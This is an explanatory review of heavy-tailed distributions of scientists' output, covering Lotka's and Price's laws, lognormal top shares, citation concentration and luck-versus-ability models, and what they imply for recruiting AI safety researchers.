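# Heavy-tailed distributions of individual research output and what they imply for AI safety talent

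## What heavy-tailed output means and why AI safety asks about it

In most sciences, a small share of researchers writes a large share of the papers and receives an even larger share of the citations. Statisticians call such output heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough for a few people to account for much of the total. This matters to AI safety, the research that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, because the field is small and has to decide how to grow. If a few people produce most of its value, recruiters and funders should concentrate on finding and keeping them. If not, the field would do better to train many people.

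Daniel and Todd (2021), in *How much does performance differ between people?*, took up the same question for the effective altruism movement, which has close ties to AI safety. They reasoned that outreach should be more targeted if unusually promising people can be identified in advance. After reviewing the research, they still thought that large differences were common in complex work, but were a little less confident that anyone can predict very large ones. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, summarised the review in *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) and similarly concluded that people often fail to appreciate these differences but also often oversell them.

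Unequal output justifies a talent search only if the inequality is large and lies in what people cause, not merely in what they get credit for. Recruiters must also be able to predict who will contribute most, because they have to choose people before their careers have happened.

### Measuring concentration

Definitions of a heavy tail vary. Daniel and Todd call a distribution heavy-tailed if, among people whose output exceeds some level x, the average excess over x grows as x rises, at least from some point on. For example, authors with more than 100 papers exceed 100 by more, on average, than authors with more than 50 papers exceed 50. The average excess shrinks in a normal distribution (the bell curve) and stays constant in an exponential distribution, which is the borderline case. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) instead defines a variable X as heavy-tailed if the average of e^(tX)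 is infinite for every t above zero.

Studies of scientists often use two families of heavy-tailed distribution. In a power law, the number of people with output n is proportional to n raised to a fixed negative power. If the power is −2, a quarter as many people have twice the output. Lotka's law, an early finding about papers per author, has roughly this form. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. This distribution tends to arise when output is the product of many independent factors. Someone who is 20% better than a colleague on each of eight such factors produces 4.3 times as much.

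By either definition, every lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed, even one so narrow that it looks almost exactly like a bell curve. A yes-or-no label is therefore useless in practice. A better measure is the top share, the fraction of all output that comes from the top 1% or 10% of people. For a lognormal distribution, the top share depends only on σ (sigma), the spread of the logarithm of output.

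The formula follows from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to describe inequality of income. *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) has the lognormal version: the bottom fraction q of people hold a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − σ) of the total. Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse operation, from a share back to a cut-off. Whatever the bottom group does not hold belongs to the top group. So the best fraction p of people account for

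top share = Φ(σ − z),

where z is the cut-off that leaves a fraction p of the bell curve above it: 2.33 for the top 1%, 1.28 for the top 10%. There is an intuitive way to see why σ enters as it does. Counting output instead of people gives each person a weight equal to what they produced, and for a lognormal this slides the whole bell curve upward by σ standard deviations without changing its shape. The top share is the part of the shifted curve that lies beyond the old cut-off.

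For the top 1% with σ = 1, the sum is Φ(1 − 2.33) = Φ(−1.33), or about 9%. Other values of σ give very different worlds:

| σ | Output at the 99th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 2.1 | 17% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 22% | 3% |
| 1 | 10 | 39% | 9% |
| 2 | 105 | 76% | 37% |

The distributions in all four rows are heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. Losing the most productive 1% of people would reduce the field's output by about 2% in the first row and by more than a third in the last.

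Real data cover a similar range. Daniel and Todd found top-1% shares from 4%, for papers per scientist over a long career, to more than 80%, for the value of start-ups from the same investment programme. The lower figure is barely above the 3.6% for the right half of a bell curve, which is light-tailed by any definition. Their figures for ordinary jobs need correcting, however. They list 3.7% for jobs such as cook and 3.0% for jobs such as mail carrier, but the standard deviations they give for these jobs (0.318 and 0.193 of the mean) imply about 1.8% and 1.5% under a bell curve, half the listed values. The gap between cooks and scientists is therefore wider than they report, though still small next to the gap between scientists and start-ups.

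Stating the top share also prevents a common misreading. 80,000 Hours examines the claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times more citations than the other 90%. This is about right per person but far too high as a comparison of totals. In the figures that Daniel and Todd compiled for scientists with long careers, the top tenth has 34% of all citations, or 4.6 times as many per person as everyone else. A fivefold difference in totals would give them 83%.

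A top group's share means little unless we know which population it describes. The richest fifth of American billionaires hold about 88% of all billionaires' wealth, by Daniel and Todd's estimate, but at most about 30% of the wealth of all Americans. Top scientists' share of output likewise depends on whether we count everyone who ever wrote a paper, including students who left after their doctorate, or only people who published for decades.

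Power laws call for even more caution, because their top shares are very sensitive to the exponent. Daniel and Todd describe an analysis of weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list in which two standard software packages fitted the same data with exponents of 2.08 and 2.20. The first implies that the top 1% of authors hold 71% of the weeks, the second 46%. Often it isn't even possible to tell from the data which family of distributions is right. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman re-examined 24 data sets that earlier papers had described as power laws, and in only one was a power law clearly a better fit than every other heavy-tailed candidate. The choice of family hardly matters within the range of the data, but it matters a great deal for extrapolation, because a lognormal and a power law that fit a few thousand people equally well can give very different estimates for the one-in-a-million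 person.

### Five things that "output" can mean

Arguments about exceptional researchers tend to conflate five different quantities. The number of papers is the easiest to count, but it depends on authorship customs as much as on work. Citations reflect how much other researchers notice and use those papers. Ability is what a person would bring to any project, and it can only be inferred from papers, citations or tests. Influence on others includes the students a researcher trains, the drafts they improve and the colleagues they steer away from unpromising projects, little of which appears under their name. Counterfactual effect is what would have been missing, or would have come later, without the person.

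A funder ultimately pays only for counterfactual effect, which can differ widely from the other measures. Suppose two groups are close to the same result and one publishes six months ahead. The first paper may collect a thousand citations and the second fifty. The first group's counterfactual effect is that the result is known six months earlier. That may be worth a lot or very little, but the twenty-to-one ratio in citations doesn't measure it. When readers all turn to the best available paper on a subject, a slightly better paper can get far more citations. Publication and citation counts can also understate a researcher's effect, as when someone publishes little but makes ten colleagues noticeably better.

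Daniel and Todd knowingly set these distinctions aside. They use "performance" loosely to include outcomes beyond the performer's control. That is reasonable in a survey of many occupations, but a large top share in their tables does not by itself show that the people at the top were much better at the work. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026) start from the same difficulty in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*. Heavy-tailed success could come from runaway dominance or from a fair contest in which skill had room to accumulate. They compare fighter pilots' victories, American professors' research grants and Olympic medals, and split each record by institutional era to see whether the shape of the tail changes when the rules do.

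Counterfactual effect can also be negative, unlike counts of papers or citations. A safety researcher might publish a technique that mainly helps others build dangerous systems sooner, or might draw good people into a hopeless line of work. When harm from some people offsets good from others, the total shrinks, so the top share rises even if nobody at the top has done anything more, and it can exceed 100%. If good and harm cancel exactly, the total is zero and the top share is undefined. The formula above therefore works for papers and citations, but it applies to counterfactual effect only if we assume that nearly everyone's contribution is positive.

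### In hindsight and in advance

The distributions so far describe differences between finished careers, but a recruiter needs the differences that someone could have forecast beforehand. In a lottery, the extreme case, winnings are highly concentrated, yet every ticket is worth the same before the draw. Research surely depends less on luck than a lottery does, but any luck in it widens the spread of results without widening the spread of sensible forecasts. The right σ for a recruiter's calculation is therefore smaller than the σ of finished careers, and models of scientific careers give some idea of how much smaller.

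Daniel and Todd point out that forecasts need not be heavy-tailed just because outcomes are heavy-tailed and correlate with test scores or early publications. A valid predictor can still separate candidates only modestly. For science, they do find evidence of large foreseeable differences, mainly because a researcher's past citations predict later ones. But this evidence is only about predicting citations, and a well-known scientist's next paper may attract notice because the scientist is well known.

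They also argue that uncertainty is a reason to lean towards a search. Even if candidates probably differ little, some chance that forecasts can identify people of enormous value raises the expected value of the best candidates. The lean should be partial, and smaller the less one believes in the heavy tail. Keeping people is easier than finding them, since an employer deciding whom to keep has seen at least some of their work.

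### AI safety as a young field

The best-known part of AI safety is alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Other researchers study how AI models work internally, test them for dangerous abilities, or work on security, policy and regulation. In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on the non-technical side, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. These are rough estimates from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and they may well miss people who do safety research part-time at large companies. Research fellowships, the usual way into the field, expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the 2025 workforce.

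In a field of 600 technical researchers, the top 1% is six people. If the field's output were lognormal with σ = 1, those six would account for about 9% of it, and with σ = 2, more than a third. In so small a group, though, chance alone could change either figure considerably. Studying the people already in the field would also reveal little about far rarer talent. Daniel and Todd similarly argue that even perfect measurement of everyone in the effective altruism movement, whose size they put at between 1,000 and 10,000, would reveal little about a one-in-a-million member.

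AI safety also differs from physics and biology in that its researchers do not agree on how to do it. Many of them describe it as preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used the word paradigm for the shared model that researchers in a mature science use to judge which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. Before a field has a paradigm, researchers describe the same phenomena in different ways and form rival schools, each emphasising different facts. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton, when followers of Epicurus, Aristotle and Plato each had their own theories and none was generally accepted. One school eventually wins. According to the study outline *Thomas Kuhn's Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, its theory has to seem better than its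 competitors, but it never explains all the facts.

Alignment clearly resembles this. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short entry by Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, describes a field that agrees on a cluster of problems but not on a set of concepts, theories or methods for attacking them. *Disagreements about alignment* traces this to foundations, since researchers may not agree on which research programmes could align a highly capable system even in principle. A specialist in computational complexity, by contrast, can usually tell quickly what type of result a new paper contains and where it fits. When Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) set out to map the literature in *Understanding AI alignment research*, they found no accepted division into subfields, so they used an algorithm to group the articles by the similarity of their text. They settled on five clusters, which ranged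 from abstract work on foundations to AI governance. Between 2017 and 2022, the literature on the two platforms they examined grew from fewer than 20 articles a year to over 400.

Not everyone in the field finds the label helpful. Kuhn's scheme rests on historical case studies, and it is unclear how to measure whether a field has a paradigm. AI safety also has a practical goal, a powerful system that is safe, and engineers have often reached practical goals without a settled theory. The label also fits some parts of the field better than others. People who study the internals of AI models now have capable models to experiment on, and can check one another's claims in ways that theorists of future systems cannot.

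Even a loose version of Kuhn's idea bears on the question of talent. A citation is some evidence that a paper solved a problem its readers recognise when researchers share standards, but without shared standards it may reflect only the author's membership of a large school. Much of what the schools now write may also be of no use to later researchers. But in such a field, unlike in a mature science, someone could still supply the approach that the rest adopt. That person's counterfactual effect might be far larger than any count of their papers would suggest, and recruiters would have no agreed test for identifying them beforehand.

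## Counts of papers and citations in established sciences

In the established sciences, researchers largely agree on what counts as a contribution, and indexes record who made each one. In *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1926), the statistician Alfred Lotka used two such indexes to measure how unequally scientists publish. For chemistry, he counted the entries for 1907 to 1916 under each name in *Chemical Abstracts*, which listed practically all current work. He covered only surnames beginning with A or B, which gave him 6,891 authors. For physics, he used a slim historical handbook that listed only outstanding contributions up to 1900, by 1,325 people. He left out firms and credited each joint paper only to its senior author.

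### Lotka's law

Lotka plotted the number of authors with n papers against n, with both axes on logarithmic scales. A power law appears as a straight line on such a plot, and the steepness of the line is the exponent. He fitted the first 30 points for the chemists and the first 17 for the physicists, because further out the numbers of people were too small to be steady. The exponents came to 1.888 and 2.021. Both are near 2, which gives Lotka's law:

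f(n) = C/n²

Here f(n) is the fraction of authors who have n papers, and the constant C is the fraction with exactly one. The fractions must sum to 1, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so C is 6/π², or about 61%. The observed figures were 58% for the chemists and 59% for the physicists.

Lotka found it remarkable that a near-complete index and a very selective handbook gave such similar curves. The similarity is evidence against the explanation that the skew comes from a few people publishing many trivial papers. But the law fits poorly for the most prolific authors, the group that matters in a search for talent. It predicts that about 42 of 6,891 authors would have 100 papers or more, but Lotka's table has only four. One of them, the biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had 346 papers in ten years. Lotka suggested treating such cases separately, since nobody produces that much without help.

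Under an exact 1/n² law, the average number of papers per author is infinite, because it is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The law therefore doesn't determine what share of papers the top authors write. That share depends on where the tail stops, which can only be determined from data. In Lotka's chemistry table, the top 1% of authors wrote 16% of the papers and the top 10% wrote 53%. A lognormal distribution with σ = 1.35 would give the same two shares. The 58% of authors with a single paper wrote 17% of the papers, about as much as the top 1%.

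Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted Lotka's data on chemists. Lotka had left out everyone with more than 30 papers and fitted a line to logarithms, which is an unreliable way to estimate an exponent. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the data most probable, gave 1.97 for the full table. This is closer to 2 than Lotka's estimate, but a power law with an extra factor to thin out the tail fitted significantly better. The factor is e^(−0.0173n), where n is the number of papers, and it cuts the number of authors with 100 papers to 18% of what the power law part would give. Smolinsky cautions that with thousands of authors even a trivial misfit can be statistically significant, but here the plain power law is off by a factor of ten for the most prolific authors.

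In other fields, both the exponent and the quality of the fit vary. In *Price's square root law*, Nicholls (1988) put the exponent at about 2.5 for the sciences and humanities and about 3 for the social sciences. Chung and Cox found values from 1.95 to 3.26 in finance. When the exponent is higher, a larger share of authors have only one paper, but the most prolific authors write a smaller share of the total. In a large population with an exponent of 2.5, 75% of authors have one paper and the top 1% write about a fifth of the total. With an exponent of 3, the figures are 83% and about a tenth.

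Claims that a field follows Lotka's law need checking. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, recalculated reported fits for the humanities and for map librarianship and found that they failed. More recently, *MASLD and sarcopenia research (2012–2025)*, a survey of work on fatty liver disease and muscle loss, reports that publication closely follows the law with an exponent of 2. Yet more than 85% of the authors have just one paper, a share that would require an exponent above 3. Some small communities do fit better. For example, *Scientometric Analysis of the German IR Community within TREC & CLEF* (2025) estimates an exponent near Lotka's for German researchers who work on search systems. Exponents from different periods are harder to compare because the index, the time window and the treatment of joint papers usually change too.

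### Price's law

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, made a bolder claim, that half of all papers come from a group whose size is the square root of the total number of authors. Ten out of 100 authors would write half the papers, but only 100 out of 10,000, or 1%, would do so. The idea goes back to his book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). *Rousseau's law*, a query about the idea's origins, reports that Nicholls traced it to an older rule about elites that social scientists credited to Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

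Price's law follows from Lotka's if the inverse-square pattern holds all the way up to the most productive author. Among N authors, about 0.61N/n have at least n papers, so the most productive would have about 0.61N. Total output is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … up to 0.61N, which grows like the logarithm of 0.61N. Since half the logarithm of a number is the logarithm of its square root, about √N people, each with more than roughly √(0.61N) papers, write half the papers. Among Lotka's chemists, the most productive would need about 4,200 papers in ten years, twelve times as many as Abderhalden had.

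Price's law, which predicts that the square root of the number of authors will write half the papers, overstates how concentrated output is. Among 6,891 chemists, the law predicts that the 83 most productive would write half the papers, but they wrote 18%. The most productive 600 or so, about 9%, wrote half. When Nicholls tested the law on 50 data sets, the square-root group wrote well under half the papers, and in some data sets people with a single paper wrote more than half. *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"* gives the probability distribution that the law requires and reports no empirical support for it as a model of publication. Recent counts show the same pattern. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* covers 14,660 authors, of whom the 309 most productive contributed to 24% of the papers. Price's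 law predicts that 121 would write half.

Polish records test Price's law more severely because the number of scientists changed so much. Kwiek and Roszka (2024), in *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades*, ranked 152,043 scientists at Polish institutions by their output in five six-year periods between 1992 and 2021. They covered science, engineering and medicine, and gave more weight to articles in prestigious journals. The number of authors per period grew from 23,166 to 93,092. Under Price's law, the share of authors producing half the output should have fallen from 0.7% to 0.3%. Instead, the top 1% produced 10% to 12% of the output in every period and the top 10% produced 44% to 47%, with no lasting trend. In a group of 10,000 authors, somewhat more than 1,000 would therefore produce half the output, whereas Price's law predicts 100.

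The Polish shares correspond to a lognormal σ between 1.1 and 1.2 and vary somewhat by field. In 2016–2021, the top tenth produced 39% of the output in mathematics, 45% in computer science and 58% in pharmacology. Over the thirty years, the share in mathematics rose slightly from 36%, while the share in pharmacology fell and then rose again. On this evidence, a field that grows fourfold does not become dominated by an ever smaller fraction of its members.

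Weighting articles by the prestige of their journals helps test whether prolific authors merely write more minor papers. Kwiek and Roszka (2026) did this in *Top performers and top journals* for 144,314 Polish scientists over the same thirty years. They weighted each article by its journal's percentile rank raised to the power 2.5, so that an article at the 90th percentile counts more than four times as much as one at the 50th. The top tenth of authors usually held between a third and somewhat over half of the weighted output, about the same as without weighting. They also published a larger share of their articles in the most prestigious tenth of journals. In 2016–2021 that share averaged 27% in mathematics, against 12% for other authors, and 34% in biology, against 28%.

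Kwiek and Roszka conclude from this persistent gap that top journals act as selection gates and help an elite reproduce itself. But the gap is partly built in, because they used the weighted score to choose the top tenth. Anyone who publishes a lot in prestigious journals ranks high on that score, whatever the reason. The study does show that the most prolific Polish scientists do not, on the whole, publish mainly in obscure journals.

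### Citations

Citations are more concentrated than papers, and the concentration seems to be growing. Nielsen and Andersen examined 26 million papers in the natural, health and agricultural sciences. They found that the most-cited 1% of authors received 14% of citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015, according to Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021). If citations are lognormal, σ rose from about 1.25 to 1.5.

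Author lists grew longer over the same years. A senior researcher whose name goes on more papers from larger teams collects more citations even if their own work has not changed. In Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, one of the two researchers listed huge teams among several possible causes but said more research was needed to establish the link. But among authors in 57 disciplines who started publishing in the same year, inequality of citation impact fell across the cohorts that began between 1986 and 2008. Both trends can be real, since an influx of newcomers with few citations raises inequality in the whole population but not within any one cohort.

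Citations are similarly concentrated within individual universities. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, collected Google Scholar citation counts for researchers at eight universities in September 2026. At universities such as Princeton and Cambridge, the most-cited 10% of scientists accounted for about 65% of the citations, and the bottom half for about 3%. The top tenth's share ranged from 53% at the Technion in Israel to 69% at Princeton.

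These totals mix fields with very different citation practices, so a biologist can outrank a mathematician without being more influential in their own field. Those differences probably explain only a modest part of the skew. Crespo, Li and Ruiz–Castillo (2013), in *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality*, compared 4.4 million articles in 22 fields and estimated that they account for 14% of the citation inequality between articles.

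Citations are as skewed within a single career. Frahm and Shepelyansky found that, on average across 15 Nobel laureates, the top 10% of a laureate's articles had 71% of the citations and the top 1% had 30%. About five of the 498 cited articles on Einstein's profile account for 40% of his citations. Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Normalized fractional Hirsch Index and Modified Pareto Law*, report a similar skew for 95 laureates, with 14% of the papers typically receiving 86% of the citations.

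Laureates are a special case, since the prize usually goes to people with a few famous papers. Frahm and Shepelyansky also included themselves and a colleague from their laboratory, and for these three the top tenth of articles received between 41% and 50% of the citations. Even so, a scientist's total can depend heavily on a handful of papers. If luck strongly affects which papers become famous, it also affects how scientists rank by citations.

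### How counting rules change the answer

Some of the differences between these figures come from the rules for giving credit. Imagine a laboratory whose head writes ten papers in a year, each with one other author, a different student every time, who is listed first. The head gets 50% of the credit under full counting, which gives every author a whole credit for each paper, and also under fractional counting, which splits one credit among each paper's authors. The head's share is zero if only first authors get credit, and 100% if only the head of the group does. Kwiek (2026), in *Nonlinear Journal Prestige Normalized Productivity (JPNP)*, cites a review by Gauffriau that identified 32 counting methods introduced since 1981 and concluded that no choice among them is neutral.

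Full and fractional counting give different answers when some people work in larger teams than others, as prolific scientists probably do. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, studied 26,876 holders of a prestigious Brazilian research fellowship and found that 10% more papers went with about 13% more coauthors. Full counting should therefore overstate the output of the most prolific. The effect seems small in the Polish data, because Kwiek and Roszka report very similar patterns after repeating their 2024 analysis with fractional counting and without the journal weights.

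In computer science, team size has affected even the fractional figures. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that average fractional output per author fell by 1% between 2021 and 2025, while its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), rose by 11%. Much of the change was in the low-output group. In 2025, 90% of that group had a single paper with at least five authors, so each person was credited with at most a fifth of a paper. Adding many such people makes the most productive authors look more dominant even if their output doesn't increase, although the high-output group also added slightly more to the average than before.

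A looser rule counts every paper on which any member of a group appears. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, found about 15.2 million publishing scientists in the Scopus database for 1996 to 2011. Only 150,608 of them, just under 1%, published in every one of the 16 years. Members of this core were authors on 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations.

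A paper counts toward these figures even if only one of its ten authors belongs to the core, so they are not top shares in the sense used so far. By the same rule, the head of the imaginary laboratory accounts for 100% of its papers. The 41.7% therefore does not conflict with the 11% share that the top 1% of Polish scientists had in 2016–2021. It shows that people who publish steadily take part in a very large fraction of science, and in nearly all of the most famous work.

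Measured concentration also depends on the length of the window, because chance has a larger effect in a short one. Suppose all scientists were identical and published at random, with an average of one paper each per window. If we count only those who published at all, as most of these studies do, the top 10% would still have 21% of the papers. In a window ten times as long, they would have 16%. Part of the concentration in any short record is therefore due to chance. Longer windows add inequality between people who published throughout and people who published for only a year or two.

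Whether those short careers count at all makes a large difference. The Brazilian fellows all had at least ten papers, over a span of at least ten years. Frota and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.75 described their papers well, and much better than a power law did. By the top-share formula, that gives the top 10% of fellows 30% of the papers, far less than in populations that include everyone:

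| Population | Period counted | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists, every senior author with surname A or B | 10 years | 53% | 16% |
| Polish scientists, everyone with an article | 6 years | 46% | 11% |
| Brazilian fellows, established researchers only | whole career | 30% | 6% |

The last figure is close to the 4% that Daniel and Todd found for papers over a long career. The wide population is relevant to someone deciding whom to train, because many trainees will leave, while a department deciding whom to promote is choosing from a population more like the Brazilian one.

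Frahm and Shepelyansky made a similar choice when they dropped everyone with fewer than 500 citations, mainly to exclude students and junior researchers. At Princeton this removed 3,519 of 5,973 people and lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.885 to 0.802, a change they regard as minor. They also subtracted 500 citations from everyone who remained, which slightly increased the measured inequality. Without the subtraction, the top tenth at Princeton would have 66% of all citations instead of the 69% they report.

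Author names are another source of error. If a database splits one scientist into two records, a long career becomes two shorter ones and the top share falls. If it merges two people with the same name, it creates a prolific author who does not exist. Ioannidis and colleagues' 15.2 million scientists are author identifiers, so someone with two identifiers could publish every year and still be left out of the core. The Brazilian data largely avoid this problem because researchers there enter their own publications on a national platform. Data cleaning can also distort the results. Kwiek and Roszka removed about 50,000 author records whose discipline they could not determine, for instance because the papers had no usable references. Those authors probably published little, so leaving them out would make Polish science look slightly more equal than it is.

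### Quality, cause and replacement

Even a perfect count would not measure quality. Kwiek and Roszka describe a study in which Larivière and Gingras found 4,532 pairs of identical papers published in two different journals. The copies in the higher-impact journals received twice as many citations. Since the text was the same, the difference must come from the journal and its readers. Weighting papers by journal prestige doesn't solve this, because it gives papers in prestigious journals extra credit before they are cited. *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?* (2026), which studies men and women among the 2% most-cited scientists, uses the citation score only to locate people within that group, not to measure scientific quality.

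Counts are also weak evidence about cause. Frota and colleagues tried to infer from career totals alone whether productive scientists attract collaborators or collaborators make scientists productive. Among fellows with a given number of papers, the number of coauthors varied in a regular way, with a spread about equal to the average, but the number of papers followed no such simple pattern among fellows with a given number of coauthors. The data were compatible with simulations in which productivity attracts collaborators (p = 0.40) but not with simulations in which collaborators raise productivity (p = 0.01).

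They read this as a sign that productivity comes first, though the test could not distinguish the two directions in five of eight broad areas of research. They describe the method as a deliberately lightweight form of causal inference, since it uses neither the order of events nor any intervention. Something else, such as running a large laboratory, could raise both numbers.

Piro and colleagues removed the publications of the most productive scientists at Norwegian universities and recalculated their departments' citation scores. The scores fell only marginally, because even very prolific people write a limited part of what a department produces. This drop may differ from the scientists' counterfactual effect, because the calculation leaves every other paper as it was. Some of those papers might not exist if the prolific scientist had never trained their authors, and a colleague with the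 same funding might have written some of the deleted ones.

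## Models of where the inequality comes from and how far it can be predicted

Papers and citations could be unequal because researchers differ, because early success brings further success regardless of merit (cumulative advantage), or because some people are lucky. Each explanation has mathematical models that reproduce the general shape of the data. A recruiter still needs to know which is right, because a recruiter can predict the effects of lasting differences between people, at least in principle, but not those of pure luck. Under cumulative advantage, an early lead predicts later success, but the early leader may be no better at the work.

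### Many modest advantages multiplied

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, published counts of papers and patents for the staff of Bell Laboratories and other research institutions. The counts were roughly lognormal, and he suggested that this was because research takes several skills whose effects multiply. A blog post by an ecologist, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, sets out the argument. A researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. If p₁ to p₈ are someone's chances of clearing each of these hurdles, their rate of publication is proportional to

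p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈.

Someone who is 50% better than average on all eight factors publishes 1.5⁸, or 25.6, times as much as the average researcher. If the same person were a tenth as good as average on one factor, such as finishing things, they would publish only 1.7 times as much as the average researcher.

The heavy tail doesn't depend on the very few people who are that good at everything. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a bell curve, so the product tends towards a lognormal. Suppose that being one standard deviation above average in a skill makes a person 50% better at it. The logarithm of each skill then has a standard deviation of 0.41, and eight independent skills together give σ = 0.41 × √8, or 1.15. At that σ the top 1% produce about 12% of the total, close to the 10% to 12% that Kwiek and Roszka found among Polish scientists.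 If the skills are positively correlated, as mental abilities are, smaller differences give the same σ. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of skills, a 26% advantage in each would be enough.

The match with Poland is only suggestive, because many other combinations of skills and spreads give the same σ. Multiplying traits together also doesn't guarantee much inequality. If output were the product of two traits that each vary about as much as IQ scores, with a standard deviation of 15% of the average, the top 1% of researchers would produce 1.6% of the total.

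Shockley also suggested, as Daniel and Todd describe in their review, that people may differ slightly in how many ideas they can consider at once. Each further idea at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so a bell curve in that capacity becomes a heavy tail in output. He labelled this explanation "speculations", and his data could not settle whether it was right. The physicist Clarence Zener (1968) pointed out that in a typical laboratory more than a third of the staff had published nothing in four years, which a lognormal cannot describe because it has no zeros. Zener (1970) then fitted Shockley's data very well with only three factors, which he interpreted as curiosity, intellectual tools and drive. He added that the samples were too small to distinguish his formula from a lognormal or a power law.

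### Success that feeds on itself

Heavy tails can also arise among people of equal ability. The economist Herbert Simon showed how in 1955, and Price, the historian of science behind the square-root law, developed the idea for papers and citations in 1976. Suppose each new paper has probability α of coming from a newcomer. Otherwise an existing author writes it, and each existing author's chance of writing it is proportional to how many papers they already have.

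The resulting distribution follows from counting arrivals and departures. The group with n papers gains a member whenever someone with n − 1 papers publishes, and loses one whenever someone with n does. Once the proportions settle, the fraction f(n) of authors with n papers satisfies

f(n) / f(n − 1) = (n − 1) / (n + ρ), where ρ = 1/(1 − α).

For large n this is a power law with exponent 1 + ρ. The fraction of researchers with a single paper is 1/(2 − α). When newcomers are rare, α is near zero and the exponent is near 2, as in Lotka's law.

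The model fits Lotka's data on chemists very well for one with a single adjustable number and no differences in ability. The chemists averaged about 3.4 papers each, so newcomers wrote about 29% of the papers. With α = 0.29, the model predicts that 59% of authors write only one paper, and the actual figure was 58%. It predicts that about a dozen authors write 100 papers or more. Lotka found four, and an exact inverse-square law would predict 42.

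A serious weakness of the model is that its most productive authors are mostly the ones who arrived first. Among authors who started at the same time, output follows a geometric distribution, the whole-number version of the exponential, and the top 1% write at most about 6% of the papers. This is the comparison that matters to recruiters, because they mostly compare people of similar age.

Models of citations had the same problem. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) describes an earlier model in which scientists cite a few random papers and copy some of the references they find there. Simkin and a colleague had estimated from the spread of identical misprints that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. One invented reference, which a publisher had put in a template to illustrate the format, collected 400 citations. Copying makes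 a paper's rate of new citations proportional to the citations it already has, so some papers get thousands more than others by chance. But in the original model, the famous papers were the old ones. The model produced a skew among papers of the same age only after Simkin and the colleague changed it so that scientists chose their random papers from recent ones.

### A personal factor and luck

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to separate lasting differences from luck. The team studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and no long gaps, and counted each paper's citations in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any paper in the sequence. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first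 paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists published their most-cited paper in their first 20 years, but the timing looked the same when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts within each career. The timing therefore came from how many papers people published in each period, with no sign that the papers themselves got better or worse.

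If all physicists drew their papers from the same pot, hits would also fall at random. But then physicists with equally many papers would have equally good prospects, and in the data some got well-cited papers again and again. Sinatra and colleagues therefore wrote the citations c of a paper as

c = Q × p,

where Q is fixed for each scientist and p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. To estimate Q, they averaged the logarithm of a scientist's citations per paper and subtracted the average logarithm of luck. One famous paper therefore has little effect on it.

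The variance was 0.93 for the logarithm of luck and 0.21 for the logarithm of Q, so Q accounts for only 18% of the variance in log citations between papers. A physicist whose log Q is one standard deviation above the mean gets about 1.6 times as many citations as a physicist with the median Q for an equally lucky paper.

Luck matters less over a career than for a single paper, because it averages out. The logarithm of the number of papers had a variance of 0.33, the logarithm of Q had a variance of 0.21, and their covariance was 0.09. A physicist's total citations are roughly the number of papers times Q times average luck, so the number of papers and Q together contribute 0.33 + 0.21 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.72 to the variance of the logarithm of total citations. For someone with 28 papers, the median, luck adds only about 0.05. Daniel and Todd simulated the fitted model and found that the top 1%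 of these physicists get 7.2% of the citations. Without any luck in individual papers, they would get 7.0%.

Daniel and Todd also conclude that career totals differ mainly because of Q, but the fitted variances imply that the number of papers matters more, because it multiplies the total in the same way as Q and varies more. Sinatra and colleagues make a related claim, that writing more papers does little for a scientist with low Q. In their example, doubling output from 100 papers raises the citations of a low-Q scientist's best paper by seven, from 30, and those of a high-Q scientist's best paper by more than 50, from 250. The second gain is much larger in absolute terms, but both are increases of about a fifth.

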